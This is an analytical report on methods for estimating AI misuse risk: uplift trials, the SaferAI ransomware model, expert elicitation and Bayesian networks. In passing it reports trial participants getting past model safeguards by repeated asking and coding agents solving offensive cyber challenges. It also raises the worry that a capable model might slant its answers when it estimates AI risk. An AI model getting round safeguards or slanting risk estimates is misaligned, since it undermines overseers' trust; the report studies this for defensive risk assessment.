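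However, a developer cannot undo what others have released. If existing models already account for 270 of the 300 frauds, withholding the new one prevents only 30 and denies honest users its benefits. If competitors have been careless, a developer bound by a fixed baseline might have to withhold a model that adds no risk. GovAI considers the marginal approach sensible in general and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. A researcher can give two groups different tools and compare their results without knowing how many criminals there are.

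That reply is sound for a model that people have already downloaded. It is weaker for a rival's closed model, because the rival may strengthen its safeguards next month and leave the new model the easiest to misuse. Some companies' policies let them relax their own safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. If several companies have such policies, each one that relaxes its safeguards gives the next a reason to do the same. A government that can regulate all of them can prevent releases that a single company cannot control.

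A developer can publish both numbers instead of choosing one. In the fraud example, it would report that the model adds 30 frauds to what existing models make possible and that AI as a whole has added 220. The developer can use the first number to decide about this release, and everyone else can use the second to see how far the problem has grown. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, reports that the company now covers both absolute and marginal risk.

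### Ways of measuring uplift

The easiest way to gather evidence is with a question set. Researchers ask a model several hundred difficult questions and compare its score with that of human experts. This measures what the model knows, but no would-be attacker takes part, so it doesn't show how much of that knowledge a person could use.

To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people working with the model to people working without it. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign participants to the two groups by chance, so that, apart from luck, the groups should differ only in the tools they have. The task may be answering questions, writing a plan or doing practical work. Practical work provides the most convincing evidence but is by far the most expensive to test.

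Researchers can state the result as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points, and the two can give different impressions. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 3% triples it, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% multiplies it by 1.2. But among 1,000 people who try, the first model creates 20 extra successes and the second creates 100. A developer that wants to estimate harm needs the difference in points, which requires knowing the control group's success rate.

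### Biological trials

Models have made the most difference in trials that used question sets. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Ten participants from non-scientific fields alternated between working with several leading models and working with the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did coding tasks under one of these two conditions. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

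These novices also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were evidently not using them as well as they could, and more practised users might show a larger effect. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

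Planning exercises are a step closer to an attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed only one, Anthropic, that had run a trial of this kind. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the group with only internet resources. Anthropic introduced stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training.

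To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise and gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contained, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the average for the six people who had only the internet. Anthropic had set 1.8 critical failures as the level it would consider notable. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

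Another comparison in the same trial shows how noisy results from such small groups can be. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while ten people using the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Either the extra day or chance outweighed any advantage of the newer model.

Laboratory studies have found much smaller effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest published trial, which Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks modelled on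 the production of a virus. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with a large reduction or a large improvement. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards, and estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

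The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the model made no difference. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, which is a sign of progress short of completion.

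Part of the gap between a fourfold effect on questions and a 1.4-fold effect in the laboratory must come from the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. A novice can submit a model's answer without understanding it, but has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand and notice when it is going wrong. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for techniques that are easier to copy than to describe. The models also gave wrong advice on one of the core tasks, which novices were ill-equipped to recognize. The group with model access requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

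### Cyber trials

The first large cyber trial gave a similarly modest result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to attempt, each a chain of linked challenges, and gave half of the participants chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chatbots' effect on whether people completed a whole chain was generally too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI.

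On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI helped people get started, which may have given them enough skill or motivation to keep going.

RAND published these results on 28 May 2026, but they were already out of date. The trial's participants had used chatbots and done the work by hand, whereas in April RAND's researchers had access to AI agents that could run commands themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The person operating it gave simple instructions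 that required no knowledge of security, and occasionally dealt with a stalled process.

The retest was not randomised, but it hardly needed a control group because people with far more time had almost all failed the harder challenges a few months earlier. It shows how much uplift depends on whether a model explains a task or performs it. However, the simulated networks had no defenders, so the retest provides little evidence of how often an agent would succeed against a company that was watching for it.

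In a more open-ended experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 experienced security testers, paired them by experience level, and gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to look for weaknesses in the same simulated network. Those with the agent made more valid findings and reached more machines, although the highest individual score went to someone working without it. Running alone for the same time, the agent did not get into any of the internal machines. Retesting the agent alone would therefore have missed much of the uplift, which came from people redirecting it when it was stuck.

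The testers with AI also went outside the permitted targets far more often. That is a fault in an authorised security test but not in a criminal attack, where the attacker has no such limits.

### From a trial result to real harm

All these trials differ from real attacks, and the differences do not all push the estimate in the same direction.

Researchers use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A stand-in preserves some of the difficulty, but the real task may require skills that the stand-in does not test. Stand-ins also leave out fear, since a volunteer in a supervised laboratory has no reason to worry about infection or arrest.

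Trials also omit steps that an attacker would have to complete. Active Site supplied the premises, equipment and materials, and its participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one working process. Suppose a model doubles success on the steps in a trial from 6% to 12%, and an attacker has a 5% chance of completing all the omitted steps, with or without the model. The chance of completing the attack then rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. It still doubles, but the gain is 0.3 percentage points instead of 6, so a developer that used the 6-point gain in its risk estimate would overstate the added risk twentyfold. If the model also helps with the omitted steps, the overall ratio could be higher than in the trial.

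Another weakness of the trials is that their participants differ from likely attackers. Most of the people in Active Site's trial were undergraduates working 20 hours a week for two months, whereas a committed attacker might spend years on the task, learn to use the models well and find accomplices. In that trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. On the other hand, an attacker has to work in secret. The large laboratory trial also included no trained specialists. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, a group that no trial of novices can represent.

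The interpretation of a trial's result depends heavily on whether the model's safeguards were on. Active Site used models without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so its result applies to someone who has already got past them. In the RAND cyber trial, half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. Suppose a model without safeguards raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, but only one attacker in five can get around the safeguards. The average gain is then 2 points. For a downloadable model, whose users can strip out the safeguards, the developer should use a figure close to 10 points.

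Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to an article on its lessons by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Righetti suggests running such trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers can repeat for each model. That would be a great improvement, though the RAND retest shows how much can change in less than six months. In biology too, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that increasingly carry out design work that chatbots could only explain, and none of the 2025 laboratory results covers this.

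Righetti does not think anyone yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. The laboratory result is still good evidence that novices gained less from the summer 2025 models than the question sets implied, though it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Several experts lowered their estimates of the risk because of the result.

### Converting uplift into the chance of an epidemic

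Even a perfect trial would measure only how many people gain an ability, not the resulting change in risk. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti estimates that a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a complex virus, together with help in planning attacks, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%.

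The calculation multiplies the number of people in each of three groups by the share who could make such a virus and by the share who would try in a given year. The last column below is the product of Righetti's central estimates.

| Group | People | Able to make the virus | Would try, per million able people a year | Expected attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
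| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |
| Total | | | | 0.017 → 0.190 |

Attempts rise from about one every 60 years to about one every five years. Righetti then excludes attempts by people who would be caught or stopped, using the same shares in both scenarios, and gives each remaining attempt about a one-in-five chance of starting an epidemic. He repeats the calculation many times, drawing each quantity at random from a range, so his published results differ somewhat from those the central estimates alone would give.

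Most of the increase comes from the graduates, who are numerous and start with little ability. But half of the increase depends on an assumption that no uplift trial can test. Righetti assumes that the share of able people who would try doubles in every group except the biologists. If that share stayed the same, attempts would rise to about 0.104 a year instead of 0.190. The doubling is plausible, but there are hardly any cases to estimate it from.

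The sevenfold increase is more reliable than the two yearly chances it compares. If an attempt is really twice as likely to start an epidemic as Righetti thinks, both chances double and their ratio stays the same. But an error in the number of people who would try changes the yearly chances by the same proportion, so Righetti's 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the added ability and from 0.15% to 13% with it.

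Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000, compared with Righetti's 2,000 to 14,000. The agreement is reassuring, but the reviewers had seen his model and numbers, so their estimates are not independent of his.

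Other forecasters expected a weaker link between ability and harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. Righetti's figures are an elevenfold rise in the graduates' ability and a sevenfold rise in risk. The two views may be closer than they look, because the forecasters may also have counted outbreaks from laboratory accidents. Novices with new skills would not affect those, so even a large increase in attacks by individuals would raise the total by a smaller factor.

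The Active Site result does not settle whether the 10-point condition was met in 2025. The model group did slightly worse than the control group, but the upper end of the interval is 2.62 times the control group's 6.6%, or about 17%, which would be a gain of nearly 11 points. The trial's tasks were also easier than the task in Righetti's condition because they left out steps that a real attempt would require, so a 10-point gain on them would mean a smaller gain in the ability to make a virus from start to finish.

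John Halstead and Righetti use the same approach for self-spreading malware in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They suppose that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the rare, powerful exploits that the most damaging worms need, and conclude that data-destroying worms would then plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year. Like the epidemic estimate, this figure applies only if the assumption is true. Neither RAND's challenges nor the security testers' simulated network measured how many attackers can now develop such exploits, so a developer would need a new trial, with current agents and moderately skilled people, before using the estimate in a release decision.

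## Estimating the risk of a threat profile

Once a developer has estimated the severity, likelihood and baseline for a profile, it has to combine them. It can rate the risk in words, place it in a band that spans a tenfold range, or build a model that gives a probability for each level of harm. Ratings are quick, while a full probability model can take months. The choice depends on how much evidence there is and what the developer has to decide.

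### Ratings, bands and matrices

In the paper that sets out SaferAI's method, Murray and colleagues point out that a rating such as "moderate" lets a specialist take account of things that are hard to count, but is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a developer predicts that a model will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays flat, the developer knows it has to revise its assumptions, whereas no later record could disprove a prediction that damage will increase "significantly". Two reviewers can also agree on "significant" when one is imagining 20% more ransomware and the other ten times as much.

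Bands are a compromise between words and exact figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses bands that each span one or more orders of magnitude. The assessor estimates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if so, and that the misuse causes harm. For example, if the capability certainly exists, the chance of misuse is about 1 in 10 a year, and the chance of harm given misuse is about 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1 in 10,000 a year. An error of 50% in any of these probabilities would rarely matter. The assessor then combines the likelihood with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a ten-level risk matrix.

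A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and an overall rating in each square. It is easy to read but can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix has one likelihood band from 1% to 10% a year and another from 10% to 100%, and treats all losses between $10 million and $100 million as equally severe. These two attacks are invented.

| Attack | Yearly chance | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss a year |
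|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a payroll company | 12% | $12 million | High | $1.4 million |
| Shutdown of a payment network | 9% | $90 million | Medium | $8.1 million |

The payroll theft gets the higher rating because its likelihood is just inside the upper band, although the expected loss from the shutdown is more than five times as large. Narrower bands would make such mistakes smaller, but two similar risks could still fall into different bands.

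Some organisations number the likelihood and severity bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. The result doesn't measure expected harm, and it can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, while a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. If each step up is a tenfold increase, the first risk has about ten times the expected harm of the second. Adding the band numbers would rank the two correctly, because they work as exponents of ten, and adding exponents multiplies the underlying quantities.

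Bands suit a threat like the pandemic attack, for which nobody could justify an estimate to two significant figures. They are much less useful for measuring marginal risk, because a model can triple the harm without moving any input into a new band.

### SaferAI's method and a ransomware example

SaferAI's method, published in December 2025, is one of the two leading proposals for a full probability model. It has six steps:

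1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider field of threats.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these four factors for a baseline world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable things such as benchmark scores that might show how much a model would help.
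5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the experts' answers into a range of possible totals.

Suppose a developer has chosen a profile in which criminal groups attack small firms with ransomware. All the figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 260 | ×1.3 |
| Attempts per group a year | 50 | 75 | ×1.5 |
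| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | ×1.5 |
| Successful attacks a year | 200 | 585 | ×2.9 |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $250,000 | ×1 |
| Expected harm a year | $50 million | $146 million | ×2.9 |

AI adds about $96 million a year, although no single factor rises by more than half. The rating in a matrix with tenfold bands would not change, because 200 and 585 successes both fall between 100 and 1,000.

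If only the number of groups had changed, the harm would have risen by $15 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $25 million, and so would the higher success rate. These add up to $65 million of the $96 million increase, and the other $31 million arises because the factors multiply one another. To divide the whole increase among the factors, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the multipliers in their cyber study, since these add up to the logarithm of the total multiplier. By that measure, the extra groups account for 24% of the increase, and the attempts and success rate for 38% each.

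To choose a safeguard, it is more useful to estimate the effect of reversing one change. If the developer could limit each group to 50 attempts, the harm would fall from $146 million to about $98 million, which would remove half of the harm AI added.

### Replacing single figures with ranges

The figure of 260 groups would be an estimate. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of each of these ranges: 130 to 520 groups, 38 to 150 attempts per group each year, a success rate of 1% to 9%, and damage of about $83,000 to $750,000.

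Multiplying the four lowest values gives $4 million, and multiplying the four highest gives $5.3 billion. That range is too wide if the four quantities are independent, because they are unlikely to all be low or all be high together. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this. A computer picks a random value for each quantity, with values near the middle of the range more likely than values at the ends. It multiplies the four values, records the result, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times.

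If the inputs follow lognormal distributions, in which a value is as likely to be less than half the middle value as more than double it, 90% of the totals fall between about $23 million and $918 million. Half of them are above $146 million, but the average is $273 million because a few very large totals pull it up. The single-figure calculation understated the expected harm by almost half, if its inputs were middle values rather than averages. The simulation also gives the chance that the harm exceeds any given amount, such as about 14% for $500 million a year and 4% for $1 billion.

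These results depend heavily on assuming that the four inputs are independent. A model that helps attackers write better malware may also help them evade detection and attack more firms, so high values are likely to occur together. In the extreme case where they all always rise and fall together, the 90% interval becomes the full $4 million to $5.3 billion, and the average rises to about $1.6 billion.

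To find the marginal risk, the analyst simulates the harm with and without AI and takes the difference. Both simulations should use the same sampled value for any uncertain input that the two worlds have in common. For example, if a typical attack costs $500,000, it costs that in both worlds. If the analyst instead drew every value separately for each world, and the baseline inputs were as uncertain as the others, AI would seem to reduce the harm in about a quarter of the runs purely by chance.

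### Where the inputs come from

Each input to SaferAI's published baseline for ransomware attacks on small firms depends heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 "affiliates", the individuals and groups who carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people and that 40% of the groups attacked firms of the right size. They also assumed that 40% of those groups both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of those that did broke in through software flaws. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

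They estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. A group's working time allowed about 150, past successes implied 350, and a group's need for regular income implied 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to working time. The figure of 350 assumes that about one attempt in ten succeeds, but the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%, which would raise that figure to about 550.

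The success rate is the product of the probabilities of completing each of nine steps, which range from 50% to 90%. Each successful attack causes about $815,000 in damage, made up of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000, which includes the 70% of victims who pay nothing. Multiplying all the factors gives a baseline risk of about $102 million a year.

### How the experts made their estimates

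There are no records of how a given benchmark score changes the number of ransomware groups, so someone has to make a judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting such judgements as numbers. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates over several rounds. Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The experts then discuss their answers and reasons and answer again in private, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. Answering in private makes hesitant experts less likely to defer to confident colleagues.

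For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. For example, an expert might say that the success rate is between 1% and 8%, most likely 3%, and be 80% confident in the range. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce the common error of giving ranges that are too narrow.

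An earlier study, *Mapping AI benchmark data to quantitative risk estimates through expert elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), tried this on a small scale by linking scores on one benchmark, Cybench, to one factor in a risk model. The later study extended the approach to a whole scenario, the ransomware attack on small firms. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

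The experts worked with tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench contains about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench contains real software flaws of the kind that companies pay outsiders to report. For each factor, the organisers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the benchmarks. They asked the experts to estimate the factor if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

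With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert had to produce 50 sets of estimates and then revise them after an online discussion led by experienced forecasters. To limit the work, the organisers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Even so, Murray and colleagues say such a study takes weeks or months.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of groups has no upper limit. The discussion suggests that it is also because quantities depend on what criminals choose to do. Some experts thought AI would bring in new groups. Others replied that the hardest part of entering the business is gaining the trust of ransomware suppliers,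 one of which had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether a group that could attack more often would want to, given that more attacks bring more attention from the police.

One of the largest disagreements over a probability was about whether the victim pays. The organisers had tied this step to Cybench, even though they thought neither benchmark was ideal for it. Several experts doubted that skill at security puzzles would make an AI any better at negotiating a ransom.

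The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. If everyone has the same information, an expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should normally give a wider range. Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between this distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. A developer that consults only one expert risks relying on estimates like these.

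### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than SaferAI could ask of volunteers, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the experts for the other eight scenarios. The model answered as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a defender of company networks. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the experts' answers.

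The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. The average of the human estimates was also above the middle half of their distribution, because a few experts thought very large losses were possible.

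There are signs that the model's estimates were made less carefully than the experts', though they could still be closer to the truth, since nobody knows the true values. The model sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help criminals less, which makes no sense when that AI can also solve all the easier tasks. Its five simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because they were all the same model. A second round of estimates usually helps human groups, but it did not improve the model's results.

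*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) raises a more basic objection to using language models for these estimates. It warns of circularity, because the system making the estimates is of the same kind as the system being assessed. A more capable model might also recognise that it is helping to judge AI risk and slant its answers. The report is based on a workshop with 22 specialists, and some of its authors worked on the SaferAI models. It recommends validating such estimates rigorously and combining them with human judgement. Policymakers may trust a human panel more, even if a language model forecasts equally well.

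### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, where criminals use deceptive messages to redirect payments. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. In some scenarios AI mostly raised the number of attacks, and in others it mostly raised the success rate or the damage.

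The estimated harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found another cause, which is that the language model often replaced baseline estimates that had a long tail of very high values with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. That lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI would hinder these attackers. The seven increases come from a biased sample, since SaferAI had selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help.

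Murray and colleagues published the full results of 100,000 simulated draws from the language model's estimates for ransomware against small firms. The middle column shows the most likely value.

| Result | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, AI of October 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance of success, AI that solves the hardest chosen tasks | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
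| Yearly harm, AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Yearly harm, AI that solves the hardest chosen tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Murray and colleagues measured uplift by comparing the averages of two simulated distributions. The $102 million baseline and the $103 million figure are not comparable, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The fact that they are close therefore does not mean that AI made no difference.

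The high estimate of yearly harm with October 2025 AI is about 200 times the low estimate. A developer with a limit of $500 million a year could not tell from this interval whether the harm exceeded its limit. Murray and colleagues do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They think the models can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. This is reasonable advice, although the two suspicious decreases show that even the direction of an estimated effect can be an artifact of the method.

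The models also leave out factors that a developer would need to consider. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, regardless of the developer's safeguards, and they don't account for defenders improving their own tools in response. Experts gave ranges around typical damage, which capture rare disasters poorly, so Murray and colleagues suggest modelling rare disasters separately.

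### Whether the benchmarks still separate models

Cybench probably no longer distinguishes well between the strongest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of it in early 2025. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran, including nearly all the easy ones. Models have since improved greatly, and by April 2026 coding agents could solve every challenge in RAND's cyber trial. BountyBench is harder. SaferAI's best result for it was 12.5%, but that came from OpenAI's o3, now an old model, so it gives little idea of how much room for improvement is left.

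The method assigns the same risk to all models that solve every chosen task, even if one is far more dangerous than another. For these models, a developer could at best use the estimates for the hardest tasks as a minimum level of risk. To distinguish between newer models, the developer would need harder tests and a new round of expert estimates.

Converting a benchmark score into a level of capability can be awkward even before the benchmark reaches its ceiling. In October 2025, the best recorded agent had found five of the flaws in BountyBench. SaferAI had ranked 47 flaws from easiest to hardest, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. It had found only two of those, along with three much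 harder ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect. The order in which tasks are difficult for models differs from the ranking, so no single position on the list describes what a model can do.

### Bayesian networks and the phishing case

The other leading proposal comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to estimate how close a cyber threat is to a limit. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but each represents one attack from start to finish, while the Berkeley proposal focuses more on the surrounding conditions, including defences.

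In a Bayesian network, each variable, such as the quality of a phishing message, is a "node". An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probability of the second. The analyst gives a starting probability to each node that has no arrows leading into it. Every other node needs a table of probabilities, with a row for each combination of values of the nodes that affect it.

In their phishing case study, Jackson and colleagues consider how AI makes messages more realistic, improves targeting, automates the attackers' infrastructure and increases the volume of attacks. They also consider AI-based countermeasures. A much smaller network with invented figures is enough to show the calculation. Suppose half of phishing campaigns use a capable AI model. With the model, 80% of messages are of expert quality, compared with 20% without it. Separately, 60% of the targeted firms have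 strong email filters. The chance that a message deceives someone depends on both its quality and the filter.

| Message | Filter | Chance of deceiving someone |
|---|---|---|
| Expert quality | Strong | 2% |
| Expert quality | Weak | 6% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 0.5% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 3% |

Half of all messages are of expert quality, because 80% and 20% average to 50%. Averaged over the mix of filters, an expert-quality message succeeds 3.6% of the time and an ordinary one 1.5%, so the overall success rate is 2.55%.

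The analyst can now change one node and see the effect on the others. If the share of campaigns using the model rises to 90%, the success rate rises to about 3.1%. If every firm has a strong filter and half of the campaigns still use the model, the success rate falls to 1.25%. The analyst can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If investigators learn that a message deceived someone, the chance that its sender used the model rises from 50% to 62%, because messages written with the model succeed more often. This is called updating, and it lets a developer use a new test result or incident report to revise an estimate without starting again.

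The network can also combine opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary set of observations, with a larger set for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert estimates that 4% of messages succeed, and is confident enough for this to count as 100 messages with four successes. If a real test of 300 messages has 24 successes, the combined estimate is 28 out of 400, or 7%. The expert's estimate has less influence as more real data are added.

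But the tables grow very quickly. A node with two yes-or-no influences needs four rows, but one with ten needs 1,024, and nobody would have evidence for most of those combinations. The arrows also cannot form a loop, whereas in reality better phishing leads firms to improve their filters, which leads criminals to change their messages. An ordinary Bayesian network can represent that cycle only if the analyst adds a separate copy of the nodes for each period, which means even more tables to fill in.

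### Checking a risk model

Models of catastrophic AI misuse cannot be tested against records of past events, as an insurer's flood model can. No such records exist, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would supply them. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues treats this as a fundamental problem and does not claim to solve it.

Even for common crimes, a developer may not be able to detect AI's effect by waiting to see whether damage rises. In the ransomware example, the $96 million a year that AI adds would be far too small to notice in worldwide cybercrime damage. As more criminals use AI for routine work, attacks made without it will also become harder to find, which will make the baseline harder to measure.

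Developers can still check parts of a model. SaferAI compared its ransomware baseline with known ransom payments. The model implies ransom income of about $2.1 million for each ten-person group. Scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people in the business, that is about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in payments that the research firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. This somewhat supports the model's estimates of the number of successful attacks and the size of the ransoms. It does not test the estimated cost of recovery, which makes up 80% of the estimated harm.

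Uplift trials can test other parts, such as a prediction that a model will double novices' chance of breaking into a network. Workshop participants considered this kind of partial validation promising and underexplored. It cannot show how many criminals exist or how they would behave, which the experts disagreed about most.

Another check, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the estimate changes when one input changes. In the ransomware example, with the other inputs at their middle values, the harm ranges from $73 million to $293 million as the number of groups varies, and from $49 million to $439 million as the success rate varies. Research on the success rate would therefore be more valuable. But even if a very good trial narrowed the range for that rate from 1%–9% to 2%–4.5%, the 90% interval for the total harm would still run from about $32 million to $673 million, because the other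 three inputs would be as uncertain as before.

Adding detail does not necessarily make a model more accurate. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, which is rarely justified, according to the workshop report. Estimating every correlation would require still more guesses, so a simpler model may be more reliable when data are scarce.

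Jackson and colleagues also point out that any set of scenarios covers only some of the possible harms, so the total may be a lower bound. A developer can still use a lower bound to find which safeguard would prevent the most harm in those scenarios, but not to show that a model is safe to release. Showing that harm stays below a limit requires an upper bound, or at least a good argument that the missing scenarios would add little harm.

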